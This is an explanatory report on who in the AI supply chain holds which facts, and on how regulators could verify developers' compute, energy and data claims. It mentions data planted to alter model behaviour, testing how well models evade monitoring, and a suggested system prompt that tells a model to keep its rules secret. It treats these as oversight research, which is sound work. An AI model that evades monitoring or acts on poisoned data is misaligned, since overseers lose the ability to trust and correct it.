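# What AI Suppliers Know: Chipmakers, Cloud Providers, Data Vendors and the Oversight of AI

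## What is the AI supply chain, and who answers for an AI system?

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that help build and run an AI system. Some design and make computer chips, some house the chips and rent out their computing power (compute, for short), and some collect and label data. A developer combines these inputs to train a model, which businesses and public bodies then use. AI laws mostly address the developer, but the developer buys much of what it needs from suppliers, and they keep some of the records a regulator would want to see.

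Electricity use is a simple example of information that a supplier holds and a developer may lack. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots) must keep technical documentation. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, can request it. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice record it on the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which includes an entry for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours. When a developer rents its machines, the data centre operator meters their electricity. Under the form's instructions, a developer that cannot estimate the figure for lack of "critical information from a compute or hardware provider" enters "N/A" and states what kind of information is missing. The AI Office then has no figure, since it asked the developer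 and not the firm that could supply one.

A developer can often make a rough estimate of the energy used in training. Suppose a training run took the equivalent of 200,000 days on one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would have consumed at most about 3,400 megawatt-hours. Only the operator can confirm how heavily the chips were used and how much energy the rest of the servers and the cooling added. In *Energy and resource efficiency*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, accepts estimates based on computing resources but notes that detailed standards for documenting energy use do not exist yet.

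The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered security, among other subjects. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how leading developers protect the physical infrastructure behind their models, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. When a developer trains its models in a building owned by another company, that company also has a role in physical security.

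### From the chip to the person affected

A single language model can depend on many firms. Nvidia designs the chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them using machines from the Dutch firm ASML that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC also does most of the packaging, the step that joins the processor to stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. A server maker such as Dell builds the chips into machines and sells them, directly or through a distributor, to a company that runs data centres. That company provides the building, power and cooling. A cloud provider, which may be the same company or its tenant, rents out the machines by the hour, and a reseller may buy some of that capacity and rent it on.

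Data vendors such as Scale AI and Mercor collect data, label it, or pay people to write it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records that Scale AI has prepared or labelled training data for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which compete with one another.

The developer trains the model and sells access to it, often through another firm. In the same dataset, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reaches OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Other firms may adapt or monitor the model. These intermediaries make the chain considerably more complex, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the roles in AI supply chains, though the big infrastructure companies often sell these services too. The deployer comes last, such as a bank that uses the model to screen loan applications. An applicant the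 bank turns down probably doesn't know the other firms exist.

Cen and colleagues call one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the organisation that receives those inputs "downstream". The terms are relative, so a cloud provider is upstream of a developer and downstream of a chipmaker. The researchers also scored organisations by how far upstream they are as suppliers. TSMC scored highest, and US federal agencies and the US military were among the lowest.

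The chain is an imperfect picture because suppliers and AI developers sometimes invest in one another. Nvidia has invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, whose training system runs on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Meta paid $14.3 billion in 2025 for 49 percent of Scale AI, which was preparing data for Google at the time. A regulator that wants information about a developer may therefore be asking a supplier that has a financial interest in that developer or is partly owned by its rival.

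### How few firms stand at each layer

Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. US competition agencies regard any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the layers of the AI industry, using figures as of July 2026.

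| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet printing machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI chips | one firm, about 86% | not given |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three makers, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud infrastructure | three largest firms together, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of leading AI models | largest developer, 19% | about 1,150 |

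For AI chips, one firm's 86 percent share alone puts the index at about 7,400 or more. The bottom row has the weakest data because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that programmers use to send requests to many different models, and excludes people who open a chatbot directly. The market for models may well be more concentrated than that row shows.

Three very large firms hold most of the cloud market, but they share it with many small ones. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics, in its *Study on compute for GenAI* (2025), found evidence of more than 100 providers of compute for generative AI, including specialists such as CoreWeave and Lambda. A rule that bound only the three largest firms would cover most of the market, but a customer who wanted to avoid it could still turn to about a hundred other providers. It is unclear how many of those could host the training of a very large model,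 and Copenhagen Economics says that further research would have to separate training from lighter work.

Cen and colleagues counted documented relationships between organisations. Starting from 36 developers, they ran automated searches for news stories, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract every relationship from more than 13,000 documents. They checked 50 entries by hand and confirmed 45 in full. They could not check the source for four of the other five.

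In the network of ties between companies, the chips and compute part contains 740 firms, and the best-connected tenth of them account for 85.5 percent of the ties. For models the figures are 1,204 firms and 84.6 percent, and for data 559 firms and 71.1 percent. Measured by an index of how the ties are spread, they are as concentrated as they would be among about 18 equally connected firms for chips and compute, 28 for models and 38 for data.

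These figures are not market shares, because a small contract counts as much as a large one and a firm that issues many press releases looks busier than one that issues few. The search started from developers, so it probably missed many firms far removed from them, such as distributors and small data vendors. Still, two very different methods both find the greatest concentration around chips, which makes that result somewhat more credible. Data, which Akimitsu did not measure, looks the least concentrated of the three. A regulator could contact every maker of advanced AI memory, since there are only three, but nobody has a complete list of data vendors.

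### What accountability means, and on whom it falls

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to somebody entitled to ask, and to face consequences if the explanation is inadequate. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes it as a relationship in which a "forum", such as a court or a regulator, questions an actor, judges the answers and can impose punishment. Accountability requires both the explanation and the possibility of consequences. A company that publishes a report but risks nothing by it is at best transparent, and one that pays a fine without explaining what happened leaves everyone else uninformed.

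Responsibility for computer systems has long been difficult to assign. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that its co-author, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, identified in 1996. The one most relevant to supply chains is the problem of "many hands", in which many people contribute to a system and no single one of them seems to have caused the harm. Interviews with engineers by David Widder and Dawn Nafus, which Cen and colleagues cite, suggest that splitting the work into modules makes this problem worse, because each group takes responsibility for its own component and may ignore harm elsewhere.

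Lawmakers have mostly made the developer answer for an AI system. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model (its "provider" in the Act's language) has to answer the questions and face the penalties. Article 91, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission request documents and information from the provider. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office may then obtain access to the model, require changes, ask the developer to restrict or recall it in serious cases, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Deployers have their own duties under the Act, such as labelling deepfakes. US state laws on the most powerful models also apply to the developer. Chip sellers answer to the US government under export rules, which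 concern where the hardware goes and who uses it.

This choice is sensible because the developer decides what to train, what data to use, and when to release the system, and because a regulator can contact one firm without first reconstructing a network of contracts. The drawback, as in the electricity case, is that the duty to explain can fall on a firm that lacks the necessary information.

### FLOP and the thresholds

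The laws give developers different duties, largely based on compute. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measure the total amount of work, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

There are two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. With 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to

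6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The other calculation starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The 200,000 H100 days in the electricity example amount to about 1.7 × 10^10 seconds of work by a single chip. At a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, the run would total 7 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips averaged 40 percent of that speed, and slightly more than 10^25 at 60 percent. A developer has the information for both calculations. A compute provider knows which chips the developer used and for how long, so it can roughly check the result without seeing the model.

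The difference between 40 and 60 percent can decide which rules apply. In the EU, a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, according to guidelines that the law firm Steptoe summarises in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its risks. SAIG, a compliance website, puts the cost of training at that level in the tens of millions of euros. California and New York set their threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

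Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for what they care about, a model's capabilities. A developer can calculate compute before the model exists, while capabilities show up only in testing. But a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as methods improve, and the Commission has the power to change the EU's threshold.

### Three routes for a fact

A firm can disclose what it knows about an AI system by publishing it, reporting it confidentially to a regulator, or passing it to the next firm in the supply chain. The AI Act uses all three methods. As the law firm Kennedys explains in *Transparency, copyright, security*, Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that want to build on their models, and publish certain material, including a summary of the training data.

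Under the European Commission's form, developers give different information to the AI Office, national authorities and downstream firms. Only the AI Office gets the exact number of parameters, while the others get a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. Developers report training compute to the AI Office to two significant figures and to national authorities as an order of magnitude, but do not report it to downstream firms. Only downstream firms get a description of the hardware needed to run the model. Developers give downstream firms this information without waiting for a request, but the authorities must ask for theirs, state their legal basis, request only what is strictly necessary, and keep the answers confidential.

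Each route has a weakness. Anybody can examine a published fact, but firms may publish very little. Euractiv reported that many developers had produced only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none, and that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A confidential report can hold much more detail, but outsiders have to trust the regulator to read it properly. When one firm passes a fact to another, it usually reaches only those who need it for practical work. The ties between suppliers and developers are also poorly documented in public. In the dataset of Cen and colleagues, about 80 percent of the relationships recorded in a given month are each supported by a single document, and private deals do not appear.

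The developer fills in every line of the Commission's form, including those about its suppliers, who have no entries of their own to complete and send to the AI Office. If the developer obtained data from a third party, it describes how it acquired the rights, and the vendor signs nothing. If it rented the machines, it reports what the operator told it about energy, or enters "N/A".

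## Which facts do suppliers hold that overseers cannot get from developers?

Energy use is one of many facts that suppliers can know better than the developer does. The table lists the main facts they could provide, assuming the developer rents its computers and buys some of its data. In the table, "firmware" means the built-in software that controls a chip or server, and a "beneficial owner" is the person or firm that ultimately controls a customer, whatever name is on the contract.

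| Fact | Holder | Does the developer have it? | Use in oversight | Outside substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Chip seller, data centre operator | No, unless it owns them | Enforcing export rules | Trade records, satellite images of large sites |
| Hardware and firmware flaws | Chipmaker, server maker | No, until told | Protecting models from theft | Independent security research |
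| Electricity and water by site | Data centre operator | No, until told | Environmental policy, checking compute | Permits, utility records |
| Emissions from chipmaking | Chip manufacturer | No | Environmental policy | Voluntary reports, academic estimates |
| Conditions of data workers | Data vendor, its subcontractors | No, or only in part | Labour protection | Interviews with workers |
| Same data sold to several developers | Data vendor | No, only its own purchase | Tracing one fault through many models | Almost none |
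| Security breach at a supplier | The supplier | No, until told | Containing theft or tampering | Press reports, leaks |
| Compute used per customer | Compute provider | Yes | Checking thresholds | Estimates from power and spending |
| Unreported training runs | Compute provider, in part | Yes | Finding models that escape the rules | Very weak |
| Origin of training data | Data vendor | Yes, in part | Copyright and privacy | Looking for known texts in a model's output |
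| Consent of the people in the data | Often nobody | Unrecorded | Privacy | Asking the people |
| Beneficial owner of rented compute | Only the customer | Unrecorded | Export rules, finding hidden developers | Company registers |

An entry that begins with "no" in the third column means that only the supplier has the fact, unless it has shared it. "Yes" means that both the supplier and the developer have the fact, so a regulator could compare their records. "Unrecorded" means that suppliers and developers seldom write the fact down unless a law requires it.

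### Facts only the supplier has

For example, only a data vendor knows everyone who bought a particular batch of data, since each developer knows only about its own purchase. If the batch contains wrong answers, or text that somebody planted to change how a model behaves, a regulator would need the vendor's list of buyers to warn them all. An outsider might notice two models making the same odd mistake, but could do little more than suspect a common source.

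Chipmakers often learn about a flaw in their products before their customers do, and they have good reason to keep it quiet until a fix is ready, because attackers also read security notices. Developers may similarly be unaware of a breach at a supplier. Thieves who copy a developer's files from a data vendor leave no trace on the developer's own systems, so the developer may honestly report that nothing has happened.

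Manufacturers also hold most of the environmental facts about chips. To work out a chip's footprint, a researcher needs to know the energy and materials used at each stage of production and the waste and emissions that result. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed research on chipmaking, found that these data are often confidential, limited or inconsistent. It cites survey evidence from 2020 that 33 percent of the chemical products in semiconductor workplaces contained at least one trade-secret ingredient, and that only 29 percent of the chemical constituents had a legal or recommended limit for workers' exposure.

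Some large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, voluntarily publish their carbon emissions, but they decide what to include, and critics say the figures understate the true impact. At present, developers that report the electricity used in training leave out the emissions from manufacturing the chips. The workshop's participants suggested a standard emissions label. If every chip had one, a developer could add up the figures for the chips it used.

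Without the operator's meter readings, outsiders have to guess how much of a data centre's electricity goes on cooling and other overheads. Engineers measure this overhead by dividing the site's total electricity consumption by that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group estimates developers' computing power, allows for ratios between 1.1 and 1.7. The group estimates that Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic, had more than 600 megawatts of computing equipment in late 2025. With 600 megawatts of equipment at full load, the campus could draw between 660 and 1,020 megawatts. Water use is even harder to estimate because it depends on the cooling system and the weather, so two sites that use the same amount of electricity can use very different amounts of water.

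### Facts that both firms have

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, relies on developers to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, but it also lets public bodies verify what developers tell them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. To verify a statement, an official needs something to compare it with. When the developer has the only record, the official can't tell a careful lie from the truth. A supplier's separate record makes lying harder, because the developer must persuade the supplier to lie too or hope that nobody compares the two records. Financial auditors use the same kind of check when they ask a company's bank to confirm its balance.

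This makes the shared facts the most useful ones for catching false reports, even though they add little to what an honest developer could tell a regulator. Compute shows how the comparison would work. At its top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, an H100 performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, would therefore take at least

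10^26 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18) ≈ 28 million chip-hours,

or about 70 million if the chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed. Suppose a developer reports that its largest run used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If its compute provider billed it for 20 million H100-hours, the developer could not have crossed the threshold on those machines. (It could have if it had trained with less precise 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast.) If the provider billed it for 200 million, the regulator would have a reason to ask what the other hours were for.

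The developer may have spent those hours answering users' questions, so the bill would not prove that it had lied. The bill could still help the regulator find a training run that the developer left out of its reports. The provider's records would show that one customer had reserved thousands of chips for weeks, and the regulator could ask which model those chips had trained. Data vendors offer a similar check, since a developer's description of how it obtained a dataset should match the licence the vendor sold.

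Two honestly reported totals of computing power can still differ. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic pays for this computing power while OpenAI does not pay for Microsoft's, and that the choice of what to count could change the estimates by around 10 to 25 percent. A regulator would have to define what to count before treating a gap of that size as suspicious.

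Developers also divide their work among several providers. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX/xAI in 2026, so an overseer would need all four companies' bills to calculate its total use. The check is even weaker for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, which mostly get their computing power from their parent companies, so the supplier's record and the developer's come from the same corporate group.

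Some developers have started to offer other checks. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and announced a plan to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems so they can monitor such figures. These evaluators should see far more than a cloud provider's bill contains. But they will be checking the developer's own records, and the bill would help them find out whether anything is missing.

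### Facts nobody records until a law requires it

A bill for chip-hours does not show the customer's purpose, and the customer may not have recorded it in a usable form either. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers log every computing job. For research jobs, the log would include the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, and the code and datasets. The developer would then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable and publish each group's share, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

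Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define. They also think the basic version of their scheme is too easy to cheat to be used for verifying a slowdown in AI development, though they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. The loopholes they list include using compute outside the company and labelling research as something else. Suppliers' bills could help expose machines missing from the log, but not mislabelled jobs.

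Governments may soon want such logs. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations, not yet law, that include a power to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Chip-hours alone would do little to help enforce such a cap, because an AI system designing its successor can use the same machines as one answering customers.

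A cloud provider needs only a name and a means of payment to bill a customer, so it can do business for years without learning who the account's beneficial owner is. A law can make the provider go back and ask its customers who owns them. Missing records of consent are harder to fix, because a vendor that copied millions of web pages never asked the people who wrote them. A law requiring such records would mainly affect data that vendors collect afterwards.

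### How outsiders estimate a developer's compute

Regulators would have less need for suppliers' records if outsiders could estimate compute accurately. Epoch AI has probably made the most detailed public attempt. For OpenAI, it starts with the company's statement that its computing capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It adjusts this figure for rounding and for a one-in-ten chance that it includes cooling and other overheads. It then assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling about three months earlier, and divides the power among the chip types according to how many watts each needs.

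The result is the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 1.25 and 2.19 million. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, gives 1.64 million. These estimates are reassuringly close, but the same two methods differed by about a third for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

Anthropic's computing capacity is harder to estimate. The main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI, its competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or the two companies may have counted capacity differently. Epoch AI cannot tell which. Amazon and Google could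 probably resolve most of this from their invoices.

Outsiders can also study the cooling equipment of data centres this large in satellite images and read their building permits. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. That fits with its estimate of more than a million for Anthropic as a whole. But satellite images do not show who is renting the machines inside. Epoch AI relies on many reports in treating Anthropic as the main user of the Indiana site, and is less certain about another Amazon site in Mississippi.

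These methods are least informative about everyone else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's working AI chips were equivalent to 16 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of these. Google and Meta had a large part of the remainder. Manufacturers had sold an estimated 20 million by then, so even the world total depends on a guess about how long chips wait between sale and use. An unreported training run could be using some of these chips without changing the total.

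A good estimate of a company's capacity also doesn't reveal how much it used to train a particular model. A million H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could perform 10^26 operations, the Californian threshold, in about three days. At $2 per chip-hour, the 70 million hours would cost about $140 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The training run would be between 1 and 2 percent of that, too small for an outsider to find in the total.

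### Kaplan's figures and the compute thresholds

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of the compute used to train its Claude models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in training methods. These compute totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) passed on to readers of the LessWrong forum in *backslashN's Shortform*.

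Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, replied to that post by revising one of them. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The guess relied on what the models cost to run and on Anthropic's profit margins, which suggested about 650 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token), and it assumed 120 tokens of training text for each of them. With the rule of six operations per parameter and token, this gives

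6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

After Kaplan's post, Nesov suggested 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second figure is about a quarter of the first, which puts it below the threshold. Model size affects the calculation twice, because a larger model is also trained on more text, so overestimating the size by 44 percent roughly doubles the result. The second figure is still a guess, because Nesov is inferring which models Kaplan meant. Nesov also halved the hardware estimate, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. Whoever rented out the machines would know which hardware estimate was closer, and could check Kaplan's statement, for which the developer is currently the only source.

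By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models of 2026 used too little compute to count as frontier models in California or New York. Anthropic may still have frontier models under those states' laws, because Nesov thinks its largest ones, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP. But another developer could apparently build a model close to the frontier without ever reaching that threshold. The findings of *California SB 53* (2025) partly anticipate this problem, acknowledging that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP should catch more of these models, though Kaplan also wrote that many used "considerably less" than 10^26, so a few could fall below the EU's threshold too.

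The backslashN post raised a larger worry about proposed international agreements on AI. Some proposals assume that inspectors can monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, but if such a model needs less compute than people thought, a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer methods need a third as much, then matching it still takes 10^26 FLOP. That is somewhat reassuring for now, but another improvement of the same size would cut the figure to about 3 × 10^25.

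One response is to stop relying on compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan sees drawbacks in this. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Anthropic would prefer to combine tests of the finished model's abilities with other measures, such as how well it can evade monitoring. This combination would probably track danger better than compute does. However, cloud providers have no record of a model's loss or test scores, so a regulator that dropped compute thresholds would lose the check that suppliers can provide and depend more on evaluators inside the developer.

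Regulators could also look at all the compute a company devotes to research, instead of the amount behind each model. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling the compute with the same labour would then speed up progress by about 37 percent. Tadepalli concludes that extra compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, a finding that favours rules restricting research compute. Cloud providers could confirm how much compute a developer had rented in total, but the regulator would need a log like Dean and Larsen's to learn how much of it was used for research.

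## Why do suppliers' facts fail to reach those who need them?

Suppose a university's exam software fails to recognise a student's face and reports her for cheating. The software may rely on facial recognition from Amazon. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes one product sold to universities that did. The student complains to the university, which has no contract with Amazon and may not know that Amazon is involved. Amazon knows how it trained the system but has probably never heard of the student.

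Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of a firm's view its "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but it may be unable to see further. This makes risks hard to assess, because a good assessment requires knowing both how a system works and how people will use it, and in many chains no firm knows both. Firms also lose facts because they don't know who will want them. If Amazon can't foresee the student's complaint, it may not keep the test results that would help to settle it.

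Checks on customers' identity and plans would help, but Cobbe and colleagues expect such measures to reveal only one or two steps of the chain. Similarly, EU data protection law gives people a right to know who received their personal data, but a company that doesn't know the recipients can give only general categories, such as advertisers. A regulator could trace more of the chain by questioning one firm at a time and following the contracts upward, but it would need legal power over every firm along the way. Some would be abroad, since companies often send data work to countries with weaker privacy and labour laws.

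Suppliers may not have the facts that others need. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a business may not know about a risk in the AI it uses: the supplier may be keeping the risk confidential, the supplier may not have noticed it, or the risk may arise only when several firms' products interact. A duty to disclose deals with the first, but the other two call for somebody to test the finished system. Facts can also be lost when a model is built from another model's output. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* explains that nobody can reliably work backwards from that output to its sources. Somebody therefore has to record the sources while the model is being built.

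### Engineers who see only their own part

Facts also get lost because engineers who build one module of a system tend to see harm outside that module as other people's responsibility. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found this attitude in interviews with 27 people who build AI at companies and universities and in open-source projects.

One engineer built a translation system from existing components to show how fast it ran. He knew that its translations could be biased, but he saw no need to warn the next engineer, who he assumed would know this too. He also thought the client who deployed the system was ultimately responsible.

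Another engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers, whose working day ran from six in the morning to nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but she feared that the system would count workers' breaks as idle time. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who inspected the videos. Her discovery probably helped stop this project, but the client was still free to take the videos to another supplier.

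The interviews had too few participants to show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that longer checklists will achieve little if the person filling them in lacks the facts. A simpler measure is to keep in touch with customers. One company offered its software in two ways, as an open-source download and as a download that required an email address. A participant preferred the second because the company then knew who its users were. Other participants doubted that they could keep track of their customers as their companies grew, especially if they had thousands.

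### Explanations that become less accurate

Firms can pass on everything they know and still mislead the person at the end of the supply chain. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies this using the example of an employer who must explain why a hiring tool rejected an applicant. The tool relies on other companies' services, such as one that extracts text from a CV and another that predicts the candidate's quality. The employer can't examine those services directly, so each supplier sends an explanation of its own part.

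Each explanation estimates how much the result would change if one input changed slightly, for example if the applicant had another year of experience. A supplier makes this estimate by running its model many times on slightly different inputs, so the estimate always has some error. The employer then combines the explanations using the chain rule from calculus, which multiplies the effects of successive steps and can also multiply the errors.

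Hopkins and colleagues proved a limit on how large the error can become. For a chain of *d* models, one after another, the expected squared error in the final explanation is at most

C^(d−1) × (squared error in the first supplier's explanation) + (errors added along the way).

The constant C depends on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. If C is greater than 1, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With C = 2, a chain of five models could multiply the first supplier's squared error by 2^4, or 16, before the other firms' errors are added. The researchers also showed that no lower limit would hold in every case.

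They then simulated chains of different lengths, in which each model could also draw on several suppliers. They used small neural networks and invented data, with 12 facts about each applicant. In each of 50 trials, they compared the chain's combined explanations for 100 applicants with those a single firm would produce if it had access to the whole system. The two sets agreed less as the chains became longer and as each model had more suppliers. A person who followed a combined explanation would also typically have to do more to reverse the decision than one who followed the single firm's explanation.

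Real chains may lose more or less accuracy than the simulated ones, which don't include, for example, a supplier that refuses to explain its model. The result applies to estimates that firms combine, whereas a chip's serial number or a meter reading stays accurate when copied correctly. To keep explanations accurate, Hopkins and colleagues suggest keeping chains short or requiring greater accuracy from suppliers as chains get longer. The employer could also test the suppliers' models itself, but this might take thousands of paid queries per explanation. An auditor with access to all the models could avoid the problem in the cases it investigated.

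### Instructions that other firms cannot see

A chatbot follows standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the user normally doesn't see. The developer writes the first layer, and a company that builds a product on the model can add its own. Each company sees only what it wrote. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's cloud service has suggested a prompt that tells the model to refuse to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

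Neumann and colleagues tested whether these hidden layers matter in six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They told the models that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists or Christians, and asked for a 200-word description of each of the 50 groups. In the main comparison, the information about the user came from the system prompt in half the cases and from the user in the other half. An automated tool measured how negative the answers were.

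In five of the six models, the tone depended more on the audience when the system prompt identified the user than when users described themselves. In the sixth, GPT-4o-mini, there was almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists neutrally to a user who claimed to be a socialist. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model described centrists as helping to preserve economic inequality.

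The researchers also asked the models to rank cases in 40 decisions about scarce resources. In one, about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients depending on where in its input the user was described as Black. A company that noticed such a change could check its own instructions, but it couldn't tell whether the developer's instructions had contributed.

All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Neumann and colleagues wrote the added prompts themselves and couldn't see the developers' layers, so they measured the effect of where information appears, not how often real companies' instructions conflict. They recommend that audits include system prompts. An auditor would need to see every layer, and companies might agree to this if the auditor kept the layers confidential.

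### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Contracts for computing power and data often forbid suppliers to disclose a customer's business. Suppliers also have their own trade secrets, such as a manufacturing process or a data vendor's method for checking its workers' answers. A compute provider may store personal information about its customers' users. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI service providers typically describe themselves in contracts as "processors", which under EU law handle personal data only on a customer's instructions. A provider in that role has good reason not to look through the data on a regulator's behalf.

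Confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires. A cloud provider may therefore break its contract if it volunteers a customer's chip-hours to a regulator, but probably not if it is answering a legal demand. So a regulator needs the power to compel answers as well as a promise to keep them secret. Reports that only the regulator can read should meet most concerns about trade secrets, although a leak would do more damage if the regulator held many firms' secrets. Customers' privacy is easier to protect if the regulator asks only for the number of machines and the hours they ran, and not for customers' files.

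Suppliers could also publish totals that combine many customers. This works well for the electricity used by a large industry, but poorly where there are few firms. If a data centre has one main tenant, the site's electricity use is close to the tenant's own. If the three makers of advanced AI memory published their combined sales, each could subtract its own sales and learn the total for its two rivals. Reports that only regulators can see are therefore better suited to the most concentrated parts of the supply chain.

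Regulators can also make large companies gather information for them. *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules under which firms must secure a contractual right to inspect other companies and must put pressure on any that break the rules. A large developer could probably get this right from a small data vendor, but a small developer would be much less likely to get it from Amazon or Microsoft, because major cloud companies tend to offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

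### Suppliers that invest in their customers or compete with them

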